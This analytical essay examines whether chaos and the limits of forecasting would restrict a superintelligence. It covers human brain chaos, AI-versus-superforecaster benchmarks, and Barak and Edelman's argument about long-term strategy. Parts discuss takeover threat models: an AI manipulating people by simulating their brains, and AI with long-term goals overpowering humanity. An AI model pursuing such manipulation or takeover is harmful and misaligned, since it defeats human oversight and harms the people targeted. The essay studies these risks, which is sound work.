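The time scale also matters. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that the slow churning of the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but that errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so the chaos would not limit any forecast people care about. The page also acknowledges that it is hard to prove whether most systems of practical interest are chaotic, because they have so many variables.

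### Are people chaotic?

An AI that sought power would have more reason to predict people than pinballs. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, gathers evidence of chaos in nervous systems, much of it from a 2003 review by Korn and Faure. The squid's giant nerve fibre can fire steadily, periodically or chaotically, although some experiments used unnatural conditions. In one small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

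The clearest experiments are on the senses. Researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below 9 flashes a second, each flash produced the same response. Above 9, the response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15 it became chaotic, and people reported that the light flickered. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned.

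The evidence for chaos is weaker for the whole brain. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary scalp recordings show chaos or only noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures do show chaos, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but a brain behaves more simply than usual during a seizure. AI Impacts infers that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, but this confuses the time errors take to double with the time they take to ruin the prediction. At the rate measured in seizures, the errors in a copy accurate to one part in a million would have to double twenty times, which would take 6 to 10 seconds, to grow as large as the thing predicted.

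This horizon, whether seconds or milliseconds, applies to the exact activity of neurons, and behaviour may be much steadier. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of twenty people over 3 to 12 days, while they talked, slept and used their phones and computers. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted what they were doing. When their behaviour changed, the networks passed through bursts of chaotic activity. This fits the conclusion in *Chaos in Humans* that brains can be both chaotic and orderly, and suggests that people may be hardest to predict when they are about to change what they are doing.

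Heninger and Johnson suggest that this might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. It could try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. If no simulation can track a real brain for long, that method fails. Stories in which an AI makes a chance remark that alters someone's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends in human extinction, would be implausible for the same reason.

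But manipulation seldom needs such precision. If a message persuades one person in ten, and people decide independently, sending it to 1,000 people should win over about 100, give or take 10 or so. The sender doesn't need to know which ones. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, objects that humans already manipulate one another very effectively without predicting anyone's neurons. Another finds some reassurance in the idea that chaos would force a manipulator to keep intervening, since a retreat in the countryside might then clear the victim's head. AI Impacts had not checked how well human brainwashing works, which it calls the obvious test. Chaos in the brain is a fair reason to doubt that anyone could control a particular person exactly and for years, but little reason to doubt that a machine could become much better at persuasion,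 which experiments can measure directly.

### Low ceilings and ample headroom

Another commenter on the essay complains that it merges two claims, that a superintelligence would not be omniscient and that it would have little room to outperform humans. He accepts only the first. He imagines an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, all cooperating and thinking at a hundred times human speed. It could not forecast the weather a year ahead, he says, but it would be far more capable than humanity. Heninger and Johnson agree that there is ample room to outperform humans at many tasks, and claim only that some predictions have a low ceiling.

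*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if the argument from chaos ruled out superintelligence, it would also rule out human planning. Planning needs prediction, and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, but humans still make plans that work. The argument would succeed only if people had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. Nobody has shown this, but nobody has measured how much is left either.

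Even in weather forecasting, people had not reached the limit of achievable accuracy. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that its model, also called GraphCast, beat the most accurate conventional system of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. This improvement did not extend anyone's estimate of how far ahead weather can ultimately be predicted.

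Predicting slightly further ahead can also decide a contest. Suppose one player measures the pinball to a tenth of a millimetre and can predict three bounces, while a rival measures a thousand times as precisely and can predict seven. The thousandfold improvement adds only four bounces, and neither player can predict the twentieth. But if they bet on where the ball will be after the sixth bounce, the rival will win nearly every time.

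## Are the best human forecasters already near the limit?

Nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for elections or wars as one can for a pinball, so the evidence about how predictable they are comes from how well people and machines predict them. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, quotes their April 2025 prediction that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought that the irreducible error in both tasks is high and that skilled people are already close to it.

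The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. An observer might have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters in 1980, the best individual forecasters in 2010, and teams of those individuals working without software in 2020. Each time, somebody found a way to do better. This history is a good reason to distrust any claim that today's record is the limit, but it is little help in estimating how much room remains, which the AI Futures Project concedes may not be much. Some of the gains also came from combining many people's forecasts, which cancels out individual mistakes but cannot supply information that none of them has.

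Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant the irreducible error to be a fixed number. Better polling lowers it, and so does training people to use the polls. They argue that forecasting is unlike chess, where a machine can win by computation alone. They think a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract almost everything useful from the available data. They also count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. This makes their prediction harder to test, because a team that may consult the best AI can adopt its answer and will hardly ever do much worse. The prediction is therefore definite only if the team's tools are simple, as in the original wording.

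### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. If it rains, the Brier score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and if it stays dry the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%. If it rains on 80% of such days, the forecaster's average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. More generally, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

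p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can reduce p(1 − p), and (p − q)² is the penalty for giving a probability q that differs from the true chance p. Someone who says 70% when the true chance is 80% scores 0.17 on average, only 0.01 worse than the best possible score. So a small difference in Brier scores can reflect a large difference in judgment.

The total score does not show how much of the error is irreducible. The "true chance" also varies between forecasters, because it depends on what each can find out. Someone with a weather radar could tell most of the wet days from the dry ones in advance, and so would have a much smaller irreducible error on the same days.

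The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring experts' political predictions in the 1980s. He later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments that identified a small group of unusually accurate volunteers, known as superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that now sells the superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) that randomised trials in the project showed that teams consistently did better than individuals.

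Accuracy fell as events became more distant, but superforecasters' accuracy fell later. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Such a large difference between people makes it less likely that ordinary human judgment had reached a limit. However, a single comparison cannot show whether greater skill multiplies how far ahead people can forecast or adds a fixed number of days. Another improvement of the same size would extend 300 days to 1,500 in the first case and to 540 in the second.

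### Markets against simple formulas

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared prediction markets with simple statistical models for American football games and film box-office takings. The markets' error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. Reeves has since used this result to argue that AI will soon plateau at forecasting, because even the simple models may be close to the best anyone can do.

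Writing on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives two reasons for doubt. First, sport is designed to be unpredictable, since nobody would watch a league in which the tallest player always won. Salary caps and player drafts keep teams closely matched, so even a much better forecaster could improve only slightly on a coin toss. Second, the market's extra information added half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Adding both teams' records to a model that used only which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market was another 0.4 points better. For films, the simple model already included how many screens would show each film and how many people were searching for it online, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure release.

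Goel and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about closely matched teams and repeated the test on the 37% of games in which a winning team met a losing one. The error was 13.0 points for one of the markets and 13.5 for the simple model, so the market's advantage was still small. Alexander remains unconvinced because political questions are so different. The football markets beat constant guesses of 50% by about 0.04 on the Brier score. The professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat the same guesses by 0.13 on questions that are mostly about geopolitics.

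That comparison shows that world politics is more predictable than football. But the extra 0.09 measures what people have already managed to predict, so it cannot show how much they have missed. The football result is ambiguous too, since a market and a formula might agree because both are near the limit or because both use the same public facts.

The room for improvement surely varies between questions. Alexander suggests that chance may play almost no part in whether AI takes most human jobs by 2050. Someone who really understood AI and economics might already know the answer, although today's experts disagree widely. An average over many kinds of question would hide this variation.

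### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander tries to estimate the limit on a scale derived from Metaculus' results. Random guessing scores about −20, an average person 0, the best AI system about 30 and professional forecasters about 35. Samotsvety, a team of particularly successful forecasters, scores somewhere between 40 and 50, and perfect foresight would score 100. He then asks how far the best possible AI would surpass the best people if its lead resembled some earlier improvement:

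| Size of the assumed lead | Ceiling | Average probability given to an event that will happen, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The step from simple models to markets in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| The step from professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| The lead of chess engines over human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander gets the middle estimate of 65 by adding 15 points to Samotsvety's most favourable score of 50, which is itself 15 points above the professionals' 35. For the estimate based on chess, he reuses his figure of three times the gap between champion and grandmaster, with Samotsvety as the champion and the professionals as the grandmasters. Three times 15 points is 45, which would put the ceiling at 80 if added to the professionals' score and at 95 if added to Samotsvety's. His figure of 85 is therefore very approximate, and the gap in chess may not resemble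 the gap in politics.

The probabilities in the last column look unimpressive, but they are averages. A forecaster that gave exactly 54% to every event that was going to happen, and 46% to every event that was not, would be infallible, because anyone could read the answer off the forecast. A realistic forecaster is sometimes wrong. Suppose it looks at questions that the market puts at 50% and says 64% for half of them and 36% for the rest, and that events happen as often as it says. The average probability it gives to events that do happen is then

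0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 54%

So even the lowest estimate implies a forecaster that can justifiably move 14 points away from an even market on a typical question. For the 62% estimate, the typical move is about 24 points. Most of the uncertainty would remain in either case. The Brier score on these questions would fall from 0.25 to only 0.23 under the lowest estimate, and to 0.19 under the 62% estimate.

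Alexander describes some of his inputs as guesswork and gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans. His estimates are useful mainly for showing that AI could be clearly better than any human forecaster and still be uncertain about most important events.

### The machines draw level

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in October 2025 superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

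By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The equivalent figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 14% and 16%. The test therefore found no statistically significant difference between these systems and the superforecasters, though this does not prove that they are equally accurate.

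Metaculus sets a panel of its best forecasters, the "Pros", and a team of AI systems the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's scores against the Pros:

| Season | AI team's score (0 = level with the Pros) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
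| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to what happened. A score of −20 means roughly that the AI team gave the outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%. The Pros' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Still, four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every AI system.

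The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with a few dozen questions each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 humans came first and second, and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. That July, Metaculus' forecasters put the chance of an AI winning the summer Cup at 15%. On 5 September, an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

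The Cup shows less than its title suggests. Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and that no question is about events more than four months away. Entrants also earn more points the longer they stay close to the right answer, which favors those that can follow the news around the clock. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The forecaster says such a system does research in half an hour that would take him a week.

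That advantage is real, but it may come more from diligence than from deeper understanding. One man in Texas built the system that won the summer Cup, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. Metaculus found that hobbyists also built seven of the ten best systems in the spring contest between AI systems. If elaborate systems hardly improve on cheap ones, forecasting may be close to a limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Or the scores may depend mostly on the language models that all the entrants share, in which case better models would still raise everyone's score.

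### Do the systems copy the market?

Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to dispute AI systems' success, but several of its objections are sound. ForecastBench last collected predictions from superforecasters in July 2024. It compares today's AI systems with those forecasts by adjusting statistically for differences in question difficulty, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this becomes less reliable over time. The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The superforecasters of 2024 also worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, although discussion and revision are a large part of their method. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams, so ForecastBench does not really test it. Metaculus' panel of Pros is a closer match, and AI systems have equalled its performance but not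 surpassed it.

Good Judgment also objects that some of the questions ForecastBench takes from markets, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, require a sports database more than political judgment. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster worries that because developers can enter new systems every two weeks, a system will eventually beat the human score by luck.

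The most serious objection is that a system may appear to forecast well by copying the market. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters beat both in September 2025 by holding at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s, but the margin was very small. Moving from 93% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.005.

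*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the objection on 423,396 forecasts of market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen, and none did demonstrably better after allowing for chance successes among so many entries. The simple models that ForecastBench runs itself scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always guessing 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill therefore came from the market, and their own reasoning made the forecasts slightly worse.

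The same caveat applies to the superforecasters, who also saw the market prices. One of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating the price, and Cassi's margin was slightly larger. A forecast close to the price may not have been copied from it, because good forecasters tend to agree. Dominus found that 67% of one leading system's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market's, but outsiders don't know what information that system used.

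A system that only repeats the market's forecasts cannot beat them, so its score would level off near the best human judgment even if the future were much more predictable than people think. Copying cannot explain profits from betting, however, since a copier would never find a mistaken price to bet against. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and the start-up FutureSearch has gained 6% on $100,000 since June. Such stories are hard to interpret, because we hear more about the winners than about those who lost. Astral Codex Ten also notes that a machine can check hundreds of markets a week for careless prices, while a person would need hours for each. The Preseen developer did not expect to repeat his success, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

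### What would a plateau look like?

If humans are near the limit, newer AI models should keep improving at other tasks while their forecasts stop improving at about the level of the best people. Alexander expects to have a fairly good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later. On his scale, the best systems have been gaining 0.9 points a month. From about 30 points in August 2026, that rate would take them past the professionals in early 2027 and to about 52 points by August 2028. A plateau near the professionals' level should be visible by then, but not one at 56, the lowest of his three ceilings, which the systems would not reach until early 2029.

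Metaculus' latest results could be the beginning of a plateau, but they are also what we would see if the AI team were on its way past the Pros. The team improved enormously between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then hardly at all by summer. The gap between the team and the Pros was close to zero in both spring and summer, and Wilson calculates that the change between the two seasons could easily be luck.

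Contests with few questions will not show whether the best human forecasters are near the limit. The forecaster that gives 64% or 36% when the market gives 50% would need about 190 such questions, if they were independent, before its advantage was twice the typical error due to luck. The Cup has about fifty, which would be just enough to detect the improvement that Alexander derives from chess, but far too few to detect the smaller improvements he also estimates. A fair test would also hide market prices from all entrants and include teams of people who can revise their forecasts.

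Even a clear plateau might reflect the limits of current AI rather than the limits of prediction. Today's systems cannot open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply the rules of probability or become overconfident. If they match the best humans despite these faults, they should forecast better once the faults are fixed. Human and AI forecasters also share at least one large error. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. An error that keeps going in the same direction is probably not irreducible, since a better forecaster could correct for it. However, these misses may all come from one mistake about a single trend.

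Existing tests also leave out many of the forecasts that matter most when choosing what to do. A planner needs to know what would happen if it took one action or another. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are studying these questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can return to a saved game, change one decision and observe the result. Forecasts many years ahead are even harder to test because scoring them could take decades.

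## Does greater intelligence help much with long-range strategy?

The forecasting contests mostly cover the next few months, but a plan to build up a company or take over a country may have to work for years. Barak and Edelman think superior intelligence helps least with plans of this length. Their 2022 essay on "3-dimensional chess" concerns what they call the loss of control scenario, in which AI systems with their own goals overpower humanity. They accept that a future system might far surpass people in many fields at once, and expect AI to overtake people at software engineering, hacking and marketing. But they doubt it would have much of an advantage in long-term strategy. According to a note on the LessWrong version, the views are closer to Barak's than to Edelman's.

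Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. The further ahead anyone plans, the less a sophisticated forecast improves on a simple rule of thumb. Beyond some horizon it doesn't improve on it at all.
2. AI will therefore have a large advantage over people in work with short-term goals, such as engineering, and little or none in setting the strategy of a company or a country.
3. People can get most of the benefits of AI from systems that have only short-term goals.
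4. An AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people equipped with such systems, rather than people as they are today.

They conclude that a long-term AI would probably not have a decisive advantage, even if somebody built one.

Barak and Edelman use "long-term" for goals that require planning on a large scale of time, complexity and number of people, such as taking over the world or maximising a country's GDP over a generation. They count designing a bridge, writing a program to a specification and choosing investments for the coming week as short-term, because someone can judge the product on its own merits, whereas nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until after trying it. A reader of Barak's blog objected that scientists also pursue distant goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work,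 while many politicians look no further than the next election. So the distinction does not divide the professions neatly, though it may still hold for particular tasks.

### Where a better forecast stops helping

Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting, where elaborate computer models do far better than simple ones for days or weeks ahead but lose their advantage beyond that. They also quote Tetlock's advice that forecasters concentrate on questions of moderate difficulty.

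A simple calculation shows why the advantage should rise and then fall. Suppose that a forecast's error doubles every year until it reaches 1, when the forecast is useless. A human planner starts with an error of 1/16 and an AI with an error of 1/256. At first both forecasts are good, and the gap between their errors is only about 0.06. After four years the human's error has reached 1 and the AI's is still 1/16, so the gap is about 0.94. After eight years the AI's error has also reached 1, and the gap is zero.

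The conclusion depends on these numbers, which are invented. In this example, a chief executive who planned six years ahead would do much worse than the AI, and one who planned ten years ahead would do just as well. Since nobody knows the real horizon for companies and governments, the shape of the curve can't show that strategy lies beyond the range where intelligence helps. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Barak and Edelman's essay took the claim to be that humans are already so close to the best possible performance at long-term strategy that even a "Jupiter brain" would hardly be better at running a company, but the limits of prediction alone don't establish that.

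Another commenter argued that chaos is the wrong model for strategy, because wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time, whereas many chaotic systems wander within a limited range. Barak replied that this growth is the predictable part of the future and that a fairly simple rule forecasts it best. He described the rest as noise, which affects complicated rules more than simple ones.

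His reply is reasonable for forecasts of the world economy but less convincing for a rivalry, where an advantage in short-term work can build up into a long-term one. If two firms start out equal and one grows by 12% a year and the other by 10%, the first will be about 70% larger after 30 years, even if neither ever plans more than a year ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that the human side would also have AI engineers and grow just as fast. In that case the outcome depends on how good each side's AI is, and the limits of foresight matter much less.

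### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI.

An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision, makes suggestions and explains how each would improve something that people can measure. It might propose selling a product at a loss to increase market share. People decide whether to do it and evaluate the result. An AI chief executive instead chooses a whole long-term strategy. The individual steps need not make visible progress, there is no short explanation of why the strategy is good, and the firm benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a chess engine's queen sacrifice, which the engine makes because it has found a good answer to every possible reply. The only full explanation of the sacrifice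 would be an enormous tree of moves. A firm with an AI chief executive would similarly have to trust the machine.

They see little or no evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games. A plan that depends on a long series of moves and countermoves is fragile when unexpected events keep happening. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI blindly, since people often disagree about whether even a human chief executive has done well. The adviser, by contrast, benefits from the fact that in computation, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, which took centuries of work to discover.

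Checking is harder in business than this suggests. After a few months the firm will know whether selling at a loss has increased its market share, but not whether the extra share will ever repay the losses, which was the strategic question. Barak and Edelman themselves remark that great executives' intuitions are often about which measure to put first. An adviser whose proposals all improve some measure leaves its human employer to decide which measure matters most, and the employer may decide badly.

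An AI chief executive might also succeed without elaborate long-range strategy, through judgment that is better than people's but that it could not explain. Barak and Edelman say that they can't rule this out, but that nothing in the successes of deep learning up to 2022 supported it.

Barak and Edelman also consider Bostrom's six superpowers. They regard hacking, technology research and economic productivity as the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who do not usually lead countries. They expect self-improvement to depend largely on acquiring more hardware. On social manipulation, they point out that it is hard to talk a dog into giving up a bone. A commenter replied that he is clearly better at this than another dog would be, since he can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. That leaves strategizing as the only leadership skill of the six, and Barak and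 Edelman think it has the lowest ceiling. But a system could do damage without holding a leader's job, as a hacker could by shutting down a power grid.

### Do clever people run the world?

Societies and firms do not choose their cleverest members as leaders. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that leadership does not depend mainly on intelligence. They also credit accumulated culture for much of human progress, since Newton was not necessarily cleverer than Archimedes but had more earlier work to build on.

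*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses data from Sweden, where the army tested nearly every young man at about 18. It links the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. The cognitive score comes from a written test of problem-solving and of numerical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. It runs from 1 to 9, and each point is worth half a standard deviation. Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score on the same scale, based on traits such as perseverance, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

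| Occupation in 2011 | Average cognitive score | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |

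Barak and Edelman convert the cognitive scores to standard deviations and find that the chief executives of the larger firms score about 0.85 above the mean, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The test could not have shown an average that high. The best 4% of men all get the top mark of 9, so a group drawn entirely from the top 0.1% would average 9, which Barak and Edelman's conversion would turn into two standard deviations. Still, the executives averaged only 6.7, so most of them were clearly not among the cleverest men in Sweden.

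However, scores within each kind of leadership rise with the size of the job. Chief executives average 5.8 in small firms and 6.7 in large ones, and Dal Bó and colleagues found a similar rise from local councillors to mayors to members of parliament. Larger organisations involve more people and more complexity, which is part of what Barak and Edelman mean by "long-term". If intelligence mattered less as the planning problem grew, we might expect scores to fall with the size of the job, although large firms may just be able to pay for people who are better in every respect.

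Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used the same army tests but defined a large firm more strictly, as one with at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion) in assets. Their chief executives averaged 7.2, compared with 7.5 for doctors and 7.1 for engineers. Most of the gap between executives and doctors disappears at these larger firms. About 17% of these executives scored in the top 4% of the population, roughly four times the share expected if intelligence made no difference.

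A moderate average is also what we should expect if firms choose people for several qualities at once. Suppose that success depends equally on ten independent traits, of which intelligence is one, and that each extra point of intelligence always helps as much as the one before. Now appoint the best person in every thousand by total score. The winners' totals will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, but their intelligence will average only

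3.4 / √10 ≈ 1.1

standard deviations above it. This is close to the Swedish figures, although the model contains no diminishing returns at all. By the same formula, someone who was average in nine traits and ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would also be appointed. No such person exists, and the formula might fail that far outside the human range. But the army's scores don't tell us whether it would.

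Adams and colleagues confirm that firms select for more than one trait. Non-cognitive ability, which the psychologists rated, was the best predictor of becoming a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. An extra centimetre of height improved a man's chances about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Together, the three traits leave most of the outcome unexplained. For every chief executive of a large firm, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of traits than is typical of such executives but never got the job during the seven years of the study.

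Height presumably helps little with strategy, so these figures partly reflect what impresses the people who make appointments. Neither study measured how well the executives planned. Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that if cleverer executives were much better, firms that pay so much would already be hiring them. This assumes that boards can recognise good strategists, which fits poorly with their own remark that success and failure are hard to tell apart even in hindsight.

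The closest thing to evidence about performance comes from family firms. Adams and colleagues found that heirs who ran them scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than executives of other firms, after adjusting for firm size. Earlier studies they cite found that firms tend to perform worse after passing to a relative. But intelligence may not be the reason, because the heirs also scored lower in non-cognitive ability and a family has few candidates to choose from.

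These studies can show, at most, how much the differences between people matter. The best human strategists have roughly the same memory, reading speed and working day as everyone else. An AI could surpass people by far more than the cleverest Swede surpasses the average one, and might do so in ways that no IQ test measures, such as by reading every document a company has produced.

### Hours of work and years of strategy

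Barak and Edelman have a second reason to expect AI to be weak at long-range strategy, which is that it would be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Suppose that the reward comes only after H steps and that each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of ever reaching the reward is then

(1 − p)^H

If each step has a 1% chance of ending an attempt in failure, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. The system learns almost nothing from the attempts that fail. AlphaZero avoided much of this difficulty because chess has few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position to try something else, whereas a company can't go back five years and try a different strategy.

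It would be hard to make up for this with experience on the job. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year. Barak and Edelman expected future systems to train on about a trillion tokens, or 500,000 years of reading at that rate (they write 5 million, apparently by mistake). They infer that training would determine most of a system's basic abilities before it started work.

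METR's time horizons are a partial test of this pessimism. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". That is more than 250 times GPT-4's horizon, or about eight doublings in three years.

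The highest time-horizon estimates are uncertain. *AI #157*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI, gave 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and a reader replied that METR's staff had called the measurement noisy. In March 2026, METR made a correction, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, that cut recent values by up to a fifth and lowered this one to about 12 hours. METR also warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable, because its current tasks can't measure horizons that long. The correction is far too small to explain the broad rise from minutes to many hours.

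The same formula shows how such growth is possible. If a system has a constant, small chance of failing in each hour of work, halving that chance doubles its time horizon. Success still falls exponentially with task length, as Barak and Edelman say, but developers can make longer tasks feasible by making errors rarer. A system that succeeds half the time at 16 hours would complete a 2,000-hour working year only once in 2^125 attempts if it never noticed or repaired its mistakes. To reach a one-year horizon, its hourly failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 125, which is about seven doublings of the horizon. METR's January analysis estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Seven doublings at that pace would take less than two years, but nobody knows whether the pace will continue.

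METR's results contradict the essay less directly than they may seem to. Barak and Edelman's claim about dead ends concerns how a system learns, while METR measures what it can do after training. A system may learn from short tasks and then manage longer ones, and the essay expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. METR's tasks come mostly from software work and have checkable results. By Barak and Edelman's definition, writing a program to a specification is a short-term goal even if it takes a skilled human a month. The time horizons therefore support their prediction that AI would make an excellent engineer.

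A ten-year strategy also differs from 20,000 hours of programming because much of it involves waiting to see what customers, courts or rival governments do, and extra work doesn't bring the answers sooner. No published time horizon measures how well an AI would do at this kind of task.

Barak has since joined OpenAI's alignment team, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, while remaining a professor at Harvard. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, which he wrote in early 2026, says that capabilities were still improving exponentially and gives METR's graph as the most visible example. He showed no obvious loss of confidence that people would cope. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's. This is a weaker claim than the title of the 2022 essay, because humanity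 might survive a system that had taken a good deal of control. He has also lectured on how AI could go badly wrong by 2030, or perhaps 2035 or 2040, though he thinks a golden age is also quite possible.

### People with machines on their side

Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if, in several key fields, the only powerful AIs were those with long-term goals, so that any country or company using short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. Otherwise, people could defend themselves against a powerful AI with long-term goals by using short-term systems that are just as capable and have no long-term goals of their own.

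This is a better comparison than the usual one between a future machine and present-day humanity, because the machine's opponents will have much better tools by the time anyone builds it. Barak and Edelman expect short-term AI to help people write far more software with a mathematical proof of its security, and to watch over other AI systems. This work would be useful against human criminals even if the dangerous AI never appeared.

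But the argument depends on the human remaining useful, and chess is a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine regularly beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would have nothing to add. One commenter on LessWrong asked how easily a "human with AI advisor" turns into an "AI with a human peripheral", a person who approves whatever the machine proposes. In a contest at machine speed, such as an attack on a computer network, waiting for a person's approval could be a serious handicap. Barak and Edelman would expect strategy to differ from chess, since the world is less predictable than a chessboard and the machine's lead should be smaller.

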